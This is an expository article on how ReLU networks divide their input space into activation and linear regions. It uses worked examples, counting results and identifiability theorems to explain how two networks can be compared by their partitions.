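# Comparing ReLU networks by the linear regions they cut input space into

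## How a ReLU network divides its input space, and what it means for two networks to be alike

A ReLU network is a neural network in which each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), ρ(t) = max(0, t). This function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its graph is two straight pieces with a kink between them. The network divides its input space into polyhedral parts (intervals when there is one input, polygons when there are two), and on each part the output is an affine function of the input, that is, a linear function plus a constant.

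*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) lists uses for measuring how alike two networks are, including studying how networks learn, designing ensembles and evaluating distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026), a single-author preprint, adds auditing networks, reproducing published results and detecting copied models. One family of methods compares how each network divides its input space, so this section explains that division first.

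### Patterns, regions and the affine map on each

The network has L layers of weights, numbered from 1 to L. Layer 1 computes z₁ = W₁x + b₁, where x is the input, W₁ is a matrix of weights and b₁ is a vector of constants called biases. The entries of z₁ are the pre-activations of the first hidden layer, one for each neuron. Applying the ReLU ρ to each entry gives the activations h₁. Layer 2 does the same to h₁ with its own weights and biases, and so on up to the last layer, which has no ReLU.

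A neuron is active at an input if its pre-activation is above zero. The activation pattern at that input is a string with a 1 for each active hidden neuron and a 0 for each inactive one, always in the same order. All the inputs that share a pattern form an activation region. A pre-activation of exactly zero counts as inactive, so every input has exactly one pattern and the regions cover the input space without overlapping. Together, the regions form the network's partition. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, and Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, both use this convention.

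Now hold the pattern fixed. An active neuron passes on its pre-activation unchanged and an inactive one passes on zero, so within the region ρ amounts to multiplying by 1 or by 0. Let D₁ be the diagonal matrix with the first hidden layer's ones and zeros on its diagonal, and D₂ the matching matrix for the second. For a network with two hidden layers, and for every x in the region,

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

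Nothing here is nonlinear in x any more. Multiplying out gives f(x) = Mx + v, with

- slope M = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁
- offset v = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃

Each further layer adds factors of the same kind. The slope is also the network's gradient at every point inside the region. Loukas, Poiitis and Jegelka (2021), in *What training reveals about neural network complexity*, use its length to measure how fast the output can change there. To find the map, we can run the network on a single input from the region, record which neurons are active, and multiply the matrices.

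Once the ones and zeros are fixed, each pre-activation is an affine function of x, so the condition for a neuron to be active, or inactive, is a single linear inequality. An activation region is the set of inputs that satisfy all these inequalities, so it is a convex polyhedron. If the inequalities contradict one another, no input has that pattern.

### A network with two inputs

Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, use a network small enough to take apart completely. It has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden neurons:

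f(x, y) = ρ(x + y + 1) − 2ρ(x + y) − 1.

The first neuron switches on as the input crosses the line x + y = −1, and the second switches on as it crosses x + y = 0. These parallel lines slope down from upper left to lower right and cut the plane into three bands.

| Pattern | Inputs that produce it | Affine map |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | x + y ≤ −1 | −1 |
| 10 | −1 < x + y ≤ 0 | x + y |
| 11 | x + y > 0 | −x − y |
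| 01 | none | −2x − 2y − 1 |

In the third row, both neurons are active, so both output weights, 1 and −2, apply. The slope in each input is 1 − 2 = −1, and the offset is 1·1 − 2·0 − 1 = 0. Neighbouring maps agree on the line between their regions. Both equal −1 where x + y = −1, and both equal 0 where x + y = 0, so the network's output has kinks at these lines but no jumps. Two of the three maps printed in the paper do not follow from the weights it gives, so the table lists the maps that do.

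No input produces the pattern 01, because x + y would have to be both above 0 and at most −1. The matrix formula still gives an affine map for this pattern, but the map applies to no input. The maps in the second and third rows differ by exactly −2(x + y), the contribution of the neuron that switches between them. The pieces of a ReLU network all come from one set of weights, so they cannot vary independently.

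Boundaries can bend once a network has a second hidden layer. Stargalla and colleagues give the example of a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. The first layer's pre-activations are x, y and −y, so its boundaries are the two axes. One neuron in the second layer has the pre-activation −ρ(x) + ρ(y) − ρ(−y), which is zero along the negative half of the x-axis and along the diagonal y = x from the origin into the upper right quadrant. The set where a neuron's pre-activation is zero is called a bent hyperplane. It is flat for a first-layer neuron, but for a deeper neuron it can bend wherever it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer.

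Six neurons allow 2⁶ = 64 strings of ones and zeros, but only seven occur in this network. In the region where x > 0 and y > x, the first two neurons of each layer are active and the third is not. Alexandr and Montúfar describe how to calculate the slope for each input by multiplying the weights along every path from that input to the output that runs through active neurons only, then adding the products. Only one path from x has all non-zero weights, and its product is −1. Two such paths start from y, and their products, 1 and −1, cancel. All the biases are zero, so the network computes −x on this region.

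Over the whole plane the network computes max(−y, min(0, −x)), which has three affine pieces: 0, −x and −y. A linear region is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network is a single affine function, so the seven activation regions make up three linear regions. Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of the term "linear region" in the literature, no two of them equivalent. Linear regions depend only on the function the network computes, while activation regions depend on how the network is built.

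Real inputs seldom fill the whole input space. Sattelberg and colleagues point out that some regions lie far from any data, and that others lie among the data but are too small to contain any examples. So anyone comparing two partitions needs to state which inputs count.

### Same weights, same activations, same outputs

Two networks can be alike in at least three senses. They may have the same parameters (weights and biases). They may have the same or nearly the same internal activations on the inputs of interest, which Klabunde and colleagues call representational similarity. Or their outputs may agree, which is functional similarity. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, use the term "functional equivalence" when the outputs agree exactly on every input in the domain.

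Two networks can have the same activations but different outputs. For example, ρ(x) and −ρ(x) have the same hidden activation at every input, but opposite outputs wherever the hidden neuron is active. Networks can also produce the same outputs from different activations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies two-layer networks without any ReLU, which compute W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations from W₁x to QW₁x but leaves the output unchanged. One example in the paper uses weights for which the hidden activations of the training items trace the outline of an elephant, and the network still solves its task. Requiring low generalisation error or robustness to input noise did not tie the activations to the task, but requiring robustness to parameter noise did. The proofs cover only linear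 networks, though the paper's simulations suggest the same for nonlinear ones.

Klabunde and colleagues conclude that functional and representational similarity scores need not rise and fall together. If two networks differ in their outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the difference comes from the final layer alone. But networks with different activations can still produce the same outputs. Klabunde and colleagues also warn that two networks may score as functionally similar because the test examples are easy, yet disagree on other kinds of input.

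### The trivial symmetries

In a ReLU network most choices of Q no longer work, because ρ is applied between the two weight matrices. Q must commute with ρ, meaning that ρ(Qz) = Qρ(z) for every vector z. Kutomanov reports the known result that this holds only when Q has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and each column, and all those entries are positive. Such a matrix reorders the neurons of a layer and multiplies each by a positive number. These two operations are the trivial symmetries.

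First, a neuron's weights and bias can be rescaled without changing what it contributes to the output. A neuron with incoming weight 2, bias −1 and outgoing weight 3 contributes 3ρ(2x − 1). If we multiply the incoming weight and bias by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, the contribution becomes 0.3ρ(20x − 10). Both expressions equal 9 at x = 2, and they agree at every other x because ρ(10t) = 10ρ(t). The factor must be positive, because a negative one would swap the neuron's active and inactive sides.

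To see the effect of reordering, suppose we add a second neuron with incoming weight 1, bias 4 and outgoing weight 5, so that the network is 3ρ(2x − 1) + 5ρ(x + 4). Its parameters, neuron by neuron, are (2, −1, 3) and (1, 4, 5). If the neurons are stored in the opposite order, the list becomes (1, 4, 5) and (2, −1, 3). The sum is the same, but subtracting the new list from the original gives differences of 1, −5 and −2 at the first neuron alone.

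Deng and colleagues count this redundancy as one free positive scaling factor for every hidden neuron and d! orderings for every hidden layer of d neurons. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, each with its own continuum of scalings, and all of them compute the same function.

Distance between weights therefore fails as a measure of likeness, because a large change in weights can leave the function unchanged while a small one alters it considerably. Scaling by 1,000 instead of 10 changes the incoming weight from 2 to 2,000 but has no effect on the output. Scaling by 0.001 turns the same neuron into 3000ρ(0.002x − 0.001), and raising its incoming weight by just 0.001 then doubles its contribution at x = 1 from 3 to 6. For this reason, *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) seeks to recover only the equivalence class of a network's parameters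 from its function. This class is the set of all settings that reordering and positive scaling can turn into one another.

Standardizing the weights before comparing them only partly works. Kutomanov removes differences in scale by dividing each hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by the length of its weight vector, and multiplying the outgoing weights to compensate. Differences in neuron order are harder to remove. Sorting the neurons by bias or by weight produces a standard order, but when two neurons have nearly equal values, a tiny change in either can swap them, and the sorted lists no longer line up. Some networks also have hidden symmetries, which are parameter changes other than rescaling and reordering that leave the function unchanged.

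Neither reordering neurons nor rescaling them by positive factors changes the activation regions. Multiplying a pre-activation by a positive number preserves its sign, so each neuron stays active on the same inputs. Reordering the neurons in a layer reorders the digits of every activation pattern but leaves the regions in place. This invariance is the main attraction of comparing networks by regions. However, the regions do not determine the outputs. For example, ρ(x) and −ρ(x) have the same regions but different outputs.

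### Five small networks

Five networks with one input will serve as test cases for the measures. Their domain throughout is the interval [−1, 2].

| Network | Where its neurons switch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The ramp, R(x) = ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1) | 0 and 1 | 0 up to x = 0, then x, then 1 from x = 1 |
| The negative ramp, −R(x) | 0 and 1 | 0 up to x = 0, then −x, then −1 from x = 1 |
| The two-layer ramp, ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) | 1 (first layer) and 0 (second layer) | the same as R(x) |
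| The shifted ramp, S(x) = ρ(x − 0.1) − ρ(x − 1.1) | 0.1 and 1.1 | 0 up to x = 0.1, then x − 0.1, then 1 from x = 1.1 |
| The identity family, I_c(x) = ρ(x + c) − ρ(−x − c) − c | −c (both neurons) | x, for every c |

In the first four networks, each switching point is also a breakpoint of the output, where its slope changes. The negative ramp has the same two hidden neurons as the ramp, but with the signs of their output weights reversed. The two-layer ramp has the same output as the ramp but computes it differently. Above x = 1, its inner neuron is off and its outer neuron returns 1. Below x = 1, the inner neuron returns 1 − x, so the outer neuron returns ρ(x).

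The identity family's output has no breakpoint because its slope is 1 on both sides of −c. To the right, only the first neuron is active, with a slope of 1. To the left, only the second is active, and its incoming and output weights, both −1, multiply to give the same slope. Stargalla and colleagues prove the general rule for networks with one hidden layer: the output has no kink at a hyperplane exactly when the neurons that switch there have the same combined slope on both sides. Changing c moves the switching point, which lies inside the interval for any c between −2 and 1, but the function remains x, so this is the simplest form of hidden symmetry.

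One can compare four things in two such networks. The smallest is a single neuron's active set, the set of inputs on which it is active (Kutomanov calls this the neuron's "activation region"). Comparing active sets requires pairing neurons across the two networks. One can also compare the whole partitions, which requires no pairing, the affine maps that the networks apply on their regions, or the networks' outputs.

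## Six definitions of a linear region, and how many regions there are

Anyone who compares two networks by their regions first has to settle what counts as a region. Stargalla and colleagues sort the definitions in use into six:

- An activation region is the set of all inputs with a given activation pattern. In the plane it may be as thin as a line or a single point.
- A proper activation region is an activation region with the full dimension of the input space.
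- Convex regions result from cutting the input space into as few convex polyhedra as possible, fitted face to face, with the network affine on each.
- An open connected region is an open connected set on which the network is affine, and which no larger set of this sort contains.
- A closed connected region is the same thing with closed sets of full dimension.
- An affine region is the whole set of inputs on which the network agrees with one affine function, whether or not its parts connect.

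Of the six, only activation regions and proper activation regions depend on how the network is built.

Most of the differences show up in the network from Stargalla and colleagues that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) with six hidden neurons. Two of its seven activation regions are the halves of the x-axis, where the neurons with pre-activations y and −y are both off and each half has its own activation pattern. That leaves five proper activation regions. The network computes −y on three of these: the two lower quadrants and the wedge between the positive x-axis and the diagonal y = x. Together the three span 225 degrees around the origin, so their union is not convex. One cut divides it into two convex pieces, which gives the network four convex regions. The cut can run along the negative y-axis or many other rays, so the number of convex regions is fixed although there are many ways to choose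 them. Under the remaining three definitions, the network has three regions.

Other functions distinguish those three definitions. Stargalla and colleagues use ρ(x) + ρ(−y) − ρ(x − y), which is zero on the upper left and lower right quadrants. These quadrants touch only at the origin, so they make one closed connected region but two open ones. In one dimension, the tent ρ(x) − 2ρ(x − 1) + ρ(x − 2) is zero below 0 and above 2. These two intervals belong to a single affine region even though they don't touch.

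| Network | Activation | Proper activation | Convex | Open connected | Closed connected | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(−y, min(0, −x)), six neurons | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Identity family I_c | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ρ(x) + ρ(−y) − ρ(x − y) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Tent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Stargalla and colleagues prove that the counts never rise from left to right for any ReLU network. They also record which papers use which definitions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) counts closed connected regions. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) counts proper activation regions. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) uses both proper activation regions and open connected regions. Published counts therefore do not always refer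 to the same kind of region.

The identity family has the widest gap for its size. The activation pattern is 10 to the right of −c, 01 to the left, and 00 at −c itself, where both neurons are off. The output is x under all three patterns, so the function has no kink at the activation boundary −c. *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Function Spaces* (2026) accordingly treats the subdivision of the input space as a property of the parameters and the set of kinks as a property of the function.

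The two neurons in the identity family cancel exactly. Hanin and Rolnick prove that such cancellation has probability zero when the weights and biases are random. More commonly, a boundary lacks a kink because every path from the switching neuron to the output runs through an inactive neuron. In the six-neuron network, for example, the first neuron switches at the y-axis, but below the x-axis the only neuron it feeds is off, so the switch does not affect the output there.

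### Building the partition layer by layer

The hyperplanes of the first-layer neurons cut the input space into regions. Within each region, the first layer's activations are affine in the input, and so is the pre-activation of each second-layer neuron. A second-layer neuron therefore either switches along a flat boundary within the region or does not switch there at all. At the border with the next region, a first-layer neuron turns on or off, which changes the coefficients of the second-layer neuron's pre-activation, so its boundary continues at a different angle. The flat pieces together form the neuron's bent hyperplane. Each further layer cuts the existing regions in the same way.

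Gaines and Bi draw a network with two inputs, three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The first-layer neurons' boundaries are three lines that divide the input plane into seven regions. The second-layer neuron's boundary is a closed ring of six segments that splits every region except the middle one in two, making 13 in total. A bent hyperplane can also have several disconnected parts, unlike a flat hyperplane.

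The canonical polyhedral complex consists of all the closed full-dimensional regions together with their faces, edges and vertices. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) credits the construction to Grigsby and Lindsey's 2022 work. Unlike a list of regions, the complex also records which regions touch and along which faces. Under suitable conditions, one can recover the network's weights from the boundaries.

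Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, study how much of the complex the list of its patterns alone determines. They treat only networks without biases, whose regions are all cones with their tips at the origin, and they list only the patterns of full-dimensional cells. Each such cell has its own pattern, so the list for the six-neuron network, which has no biases, contains five patterns.

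Finkel and colleagues call a network pattern-stable if all sufficiently small changes to its weights leave its list of activation patterns unchanged. The six-neuron network is not pattern-stable. Its first layer contains the neurons y and −y, which are never active together. If we tilt the second to −y + εx for a small positive ε, both become active in the thin wedge 0 < y < εx, and a new pattern appears. Finkel and colleagues show that a network with one hidden layer is pattern-stable exactly when every set of r rows of its first weight matrix is linearly independent, where r is the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of hidden neurons. At every depth, the set of weights for which a network is not pattern-stable has measure zero. So a network whose weights contain no exact coincidences should keep its list under small enough changes, though the theorem gives no bound on how small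 they must be.

With one hidden layer, two networks with the same pattern list also have complexes whose cells correspond and meet in the same way. This does not always hold in deeper networks. Finkel and colleagues give a counterexample with three inputs and two hidden layers, the first with four neurons and the second with one. Having the same pattern list is therefore a weaker condition than having matching complexes.

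### The maximum and the typical number

For one hidden layer the count follows from a classical result about hyperplanes, which Montúfar and colleagues take from Zaslavsky's work of 1975. A layer of n neurons with d inputs makes at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. Three lines in the plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. The layer reaches this maximum exactly when its hyperplanes are in general position, which random weights ensure with probability one. Eight neurons with four inputs make 163 regions, and in Gaines and Bi's experiments every trained network of that shape had exactly 163. The number of regions therefore cannot distinguish between two such networks, whatever they learned.

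A deeper network with N hidden neurons has at most 2ᴺ regions, the number of possible activation patterns. Montúfar and colleagues explain the effect of depth by comparing a layer to a fold. Four ReLU neurons can compute |x| and |y|, which folds the plane twice so that its four quadrants lie on top of one another. Any boundary that a later layer adds to the folded plane then appears four times in the original plane. If the next layer folds the plane again, the number of copies multiplies again, so the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

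Such constructions need carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick take a known example, a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth that needs only 3n + 4 neurons, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the network's weights and biases. Most of the teeth disappear. Montúfar and colleagues had argued that a sufficiently small disturbance never lowers the number of linear regions, so networks with very many regions have a positive, though perhaps tiny, probability. The two findings are compatible because noise of 0.1 is not sufficiently small for this function.

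For randomly initialised networks, Hanin and Rolnick bound the expected amount of boundary. Let K be a bounded part of the input space. Then

E[size of the boundary inside K] / volume of K ≤ 2 · C_grad · C_bias · N.

With one input, the size of the boundary is the number of breakpoints; with two, it is a total length; and with three, a total area. C_grad bounds the average steepness of the neurons' pre-activations, and C_bias is the maximum probability density of any bias. For standard initialisation, C_grad depends on depth only through the sum of 1/width over the layers, so the expected number of regions along a line segment is proportional to the number of neurons and not exponential in depth. Each neuron adds only a few breakpoints on average because a pre-activation of moderate slope cannot cross zero very often.

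The experiments agree with this. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image. At initialisation the count was very close to N, the number of neurons. It dipped early in training and then recovered, staying within a small factor of its starting value. The average distance from an input to the nearest boundary stayed roughly between 0.4/N and 1.5/N.

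These results concern lines and boundary sizes, and the total number of regions can still be enormous when there are many inputs. For a layer of n neurons in general position with at least n inputs, the classical formula gives 2ⁿ regions, so a first layer of 64 neurons cuts a 784-dimensional space into 2⁶⁴ regions, about 18 quintillion. Hanin and Rolnick suggest Nᵈ as an unproved heuristic for the total. It cannot hold for the MNIST networks, which have 192 neurons and 784 inputs, because 192⁷⁸⁴ far exceeds the upper limit of 2¹⁹².

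### The difficulty of counting

Stargalla and colleagues show that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region, under all six definitions. Counting such a network's regions exactly is #P-hard under all six. In the worst case, it is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm. Whether a fast algorithm can get the count right to within a polynomial factor remains open.

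Deciding whether a network has more than one region is already NP-complete with two hidden layers, under any of the four definitions that depend only on the function. The proof turns a logical formula in n variables into a network that outputs zero except for a small bump around each solution, which is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. Each bump lies within 1/(n + 1) of its solution in every coordinate. The network therefore has more than one region exactly when the formula has a solution. For activation regions the decision remains trivial, because any non-zero weight in the first layer produces a second region.

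Even approximating the number of linear regions is hard. For networks with n inputs and three or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to compute an estimate that is never above the true count and never below a fixed fraction of it, if that fraction is larger than 1/(2ⁿ + 1). Stargalla and colleagues prove a somewhat weaker hardness result for two hidden layers. Their method also shows that deciding whether two networks compute the same function takes polynomial time with one hidden layer and is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one.

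These results apply to networks built to be hard, and trained networks may be easier. But the proof also shows how sampling can miss a region, since a network can give the same output at every sampled input and still have a second region in a tiny box.

### Which regions touch

Gaines and Bi study the graph with a node for each region and an edge between any two regions that share a face. Their theorems hold with probability one over the weights. In a network with d inputs, a region has at most 2d neighbours on average, whatever the width and depth. Every region has at least as many neighbours as the smaller of d and the number of first-layer neurons. Adding neurons to the last layer, or in a new layer after it, raises the average. With a single hidden layer, the average tends to 2d as the layer widens.

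In the 13-region example, the three lines alone consist of nine segments, each shared by two regions, so their seven regions have 18/7 ≈ 2.6 neighbours on average. The ring adds six segments and splits six of the old ones in two, which makes 21 segments. The 13 regions therefore have 42/13 ≈ 3.2 neighbours on average, still below 2d = 4.

A second theorem concerns the graph's diameter, the largest number of faces one must cross to get from any region to any other by the shortest route. For ℓ hidden layers of at most m neurons each, it is at most (m + 1)^ℓ, however many inputs there are. Gaines and Bi measured the following in networks that they trained on synthetic clusters:

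| Inputs | Hidden layers | Regions (mean) | Average neighbours | Diameter (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 of 16 neurons | 2,517 | 7.32 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 4 of 16 neurons | 624,000 | 7.85 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 1 of 16 neurons | 6,885 | 9.02 | 23.2 |
| 5 | 4 of 16 neurons | 5,030,000 | 9.80 | 70.9 |

The diameters are midpoints between an upper and a lower estimate, and they tend to be too high. With one hidden layer, the distance between two regions is the number of hyperplanes that separate them, so for 16 neurons in general position the true diameter is 16, not 22 or 23. A diameter of 16 is just under the limit of 17 for these networks. With four hidden layers, the limit is 17⁴ = 83,521, and the estimates are far below it.

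Gaines and Bi also trained networks on MNIST, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and on California house prices. In all three cases, the regions that held training data tended to have more than 2d neighbours, the limit for the average over all regions. They do not claim to know why. Larger regions are more likely to contain a data point and may also have more sides, so size could explain some of the difference.

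The graph also gives a distance between two regions of the same network, the length of the shortest path between them. Gaines and Bi prefer this to the commonly used Hamming distance, which is the number of neurons whose state differs. A path between two regions may have to cross the same bent hyperplane more than once, and the Hamming distance misses these repeated crossings.

### Finding the regions of an actual network

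Exact enumeration starts from one region and works outwards. The algorithm runs the network on any input, records the pattern and writes down the inequality that each neuron imposes. For each inequality, it solves a linear program to check whether relaxing it would enlarge the region. If so, the neuron's boundary is a side of the region, and flipping that neuron's digit gives the pattern of the neighbour across it. The algorithm then repeats this for every new neighbour. With 64 neurons and five million regions, this takes about 320 million linear programs. Stargalla and colleagues list several algorithms of this type, and others that use mixed-integer programming to count regions in a bounded part of the input space.

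When a network has hundreds of inputs, researchers look at slices of the input space rather than the whole space. Hanin and Rolnick took the plane through three MNIST images of different digits and computed every region boundary inside a square of it. They also counted regions exactly along lines, adding one layer at a time and splitting the line into smaller intervals. An activation region is convex, so a line or plane that crosses it meets it in a single piece, and researchers don't count it twice. But a linear region need not be convex, so it may appear in a slice as several separate pieces.

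The method that needs the least compute is to run the network on a set of inputs and collect the patterns that occur. It needs one pass per input, so it works for a network of any size.

| Method | Size reached | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | Gaines and Bi: 64 neurons, 5 inputs, about 5 million regions | Lower-dimensional regions, and possibly very thin ones |
| Two-dimensional slice | Hanin and Rolnick: 192 neurons, 784 inputs, about 40,000 regions in one square | Every region outside the slice |
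| Counting along lines | Hanin and Rolnick: three hidden layers, 784 inputs, 100 lines in each of six runs | Every region off the lines, and the shapes of those on them |
| Sampling at data points | Gaines and Bi: 10,000 training points, 128 neurons | Regions without a sampled point, and where the boundaries run |

Even exact enumeration can fall slightly short. For one layer of 16 neurons and five inputs, the formula gives 6,885 regions, but Gaines and Bi report a mean of 6,884.87, so at least one run found too few, perhaps because of rounding. The method also becomes impractical for networks of modest size. For the house-price network, with eight inputs and 128 neurons, they stopped after eight million regions and then added the regions containing their sampled training points. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they enumerated only the last few layers, taking as input a hidden representation of five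 or ten dimensions instead of the image. The resulting partition describes only part of the network, and it divides a hidden space that two networks with different earlier layers do not share.

A similarity score therefore depends on the definition of a region and on which inputs are sampled. For example, I₀ and I₋₁, two members of the identity family that switch at 0 and 1 respectively, have the same number of regions under every definition. Their linear regions are identical, since each network has only one. But their activation patterns differ everywhere between 0 and 1, which is a third of the interval [−1, 2]. Agreement between their activation patterns can therefore range from zero, if all the sampled inputs are between 0 and 1, to perfect, if they are all above 1.

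Sampling can also miss a real difference. At the inputs −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, the ramp and the shifted ramp both have the patterns 00, 10 and 11, yet their outputs at 0.5 are 0.5 and 0.4. Their patterns differ only between 0 and 0.1 and between 1 and 1.1, which together make up one fifteenth of the interval [−1, 2]. Ten inputs drawn at random from this interval miss both stretches about half the time.

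## When the partition determines the network, and when it does not

Even when sampling is no obstacle, two networks with exactly the same partition need not behave alike. They would if the partition fixed every parameter, because networks with equal parameters compute the same function. But the theorem that equal partitions imply equal parameters holds only under several conditions, and it does not cover the output layer.

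### What the boundaries reveal

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) proves two theorems about fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. Both theorems assume that no two neighbouring activation regions have the same affine map (the Linear Regions Assumption), so the output has a kink at every boundary. Both also exclude a measure-zero set of networks, and a network with random weights falls outside this set with probability one.

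By the first theorem, a neuron's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer. The second theorem also assumes that the boundaries of any two connected neurons intersect. The boundaries then determine the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, and the weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to reordering and positive scaling.

Bends in the boundaries show the order of the layers. Where two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the neuron in the deeper layer. If neither bends, the two neurons are in the same layer. Both can bend at the same point only if a third boundary also passes through that point, which happens with probability zero.

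The size of a bend shows the weight. Take a network with inputs x and y whose first-layer neurons have the pre-activations x and y, and a second-layer neuron with the pre-activation

z = 2ρ(x) + ρ(y) − 1.

In the upper left quadrant z equals y − 1, so the neuron's boundary is the horizontal line y = 1. This line meets the y-axis at (0, 1), where the first neuron switches on. In the upper right quadrant z equals 2x + y − 1, so the boundary runs down with slope −2 until it meets the x-axis at (½, 0). There the other first-layer neuron switches off, and the boundary continues as the vertical line x = ½.

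Someone who knew only these boundaries could work backwards to the network. The axes never bend, so they belong to first-layer neurons, and the bent line belongs to a second-layer neuron. The bent line is horizontal to the left of the y-axis, so x does not affect z there, and the first neuron must be inactive on the left and active on the right. By the same reasoning, the other first-layer neuron is active above the x-axis. So z has the form vρ(x) + wρ(y) + c. Multiplying v, w and c by a common factor does not move the line, so we can set w = 1. In the upper right quadrant the boundary is then vx + y + c = 0, which has slope −v. The slope is −2, so v = 2, and the line passes through (0, 1), so c = −1.

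The general case works the same way. When the boundary of z crosses the boundary of a neuron in the previous layer, the gradient of z changes from g to g + va, where a is the gradient of the earlier neuron's pre-activation and v is the weight between the two neurons. The boundary of z is perpendicular to the gradient of z on both sides of the crossing, so once g and a are known, only one value of v makes g + va perpendicular to the new stretch of boundary.

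If two neurons' boundaries never meet, there is no bend from which to measure the weight between them, and sometimes that weight is not uniquely determined. Rolnick and Körding give the example of neurons that are never active together. In ρ(ρ(−x) − ρ(x) − 1), for instance, the outer neuron is active only when x < −1, where ρ(x) is zero. Replacing −ρ(x) with −5ρ(x), or deleting it, changes neither the output nor the outer neuron's boundary.

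With a single input, boundaries are isolated points, so two neurons' boundaries meet only by coincidence. The second theorem therefore does not apply to the two-layer ramp. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) uses this network and the ramp to show that networks of different depth can compute the same function. The two networks also have the same breakpoints, and their activation regions differ only at x = 1. So the partition of a one-input network does not even determine its number of layers.

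### What the boundaries leave open

Two networks can have the same partition but compute different functions, as the ramp and the negative ramp do. The second theorem is consistent with this because it recovers only the hidden layers. The function aρ(x) + bρ(x − 1) + c has the same partition as the ramp for all values of a, b and c.

In larger networks, too, the partition does not determine the output layer. If someone freezes a classifier's hidden layers and retrains its output layer on scrambled labels, every activation region stays where it was. With 64 neurons in the last hidden layer and ten outputs, the partition leaves 650 weights and biases unconstrained.

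Output weights also matter when a similarity score compares partitions that are close but not equal. For every positive K, the boundaries of Kρ(x) and Kρ(x − 0.1) are 0.1 apart, but the outputs differ by 0.1K wherever x is above 0.1.

Boundaries also don't show which side of a neuron in the last hidden layer is active. For example, ρ(x) and ρ(−x) both have their only boundary at zero. In earlier layers, the bends in the next layer's boundaries show which side is active, as they did for the neurons x and y above, but the last hidden layer has no hidden layer after it. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* therefore restates the second theorem with the sign of each neuron in the last hidden layer left undetermined.

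Knowing the outputs usually settles these signs, but not always. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives a pair of networks with three hidden neurons each:

p(x, y) = ρ(x + y − 2) + ρ(−x − 1) + ρ(−y − 1) − 6

q(x, y) = ρ(−x − y + 2) + ρ(x + 1) + ρ(y + 1) − 10

Both networks have the boundaries x + y = 2, x = −1 and y = −1, but each neuron in q is active where its counterpart in p is not. At the origin, all three neurons of p are off, all three neurons of q are on, and both networks output −6. They agree everywhere else too, because ρ(t) − ρ(−t) = t and so p − q = (x + y − 2) + (−x − 1) + (−y − 1) + 4 = 0. Flipping the neurons leaves the function unchanged only because the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) add up to zero, which random weight vectors almost never do.

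### Breakpoints that later layers erase

The Linear Regions Assumption fails wherever inactive neurons keep a boundary's kink from reaching the output, as in the six-neuron network. If the second-layer neuron z from the example above is the only one in its layer, the kinks along the parts of the two axes below and to the left of z's bent boundary don't reach the output, because z is off there.

A second neuron in the layer, with pre-activation 2 − ρ(x) − ρ(y), would be active wherever z is not, because ρ(x) + ρ(y) is at most 1 there. Every input would then activate at least one neuron in the second layer. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* calls such a layer "transparent", a term from Phuong and Lampert (2020). The term means that the layer lets earlier breakpoints through to the output, not that the network is interpretable.

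The 2026 theorems mostly concern generic parameters, which avoid a finite list of exact coincidences, such as three boundaries in the plane meeting at one point or products of weights that cancel. Almost all parameter settings are generic. In a generic network, a boundary loses its kink only where all the neurons of some later layer are off, so the Linear Regions Assumption holds if every layer from the second onwards is transparent.

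If a layer has n neurons whose random weights and biases are symmetric around zero, the probability that all of them are off at a given input is 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a thousand for ten neurons. The probability that they are all off for at least one input is higher, and training can raise or lower it.

### Equal functions with different partitions

Two networks can also compute the same function with different partitions. In the identity family I_c, changing c moves the boundary but does not change the output.

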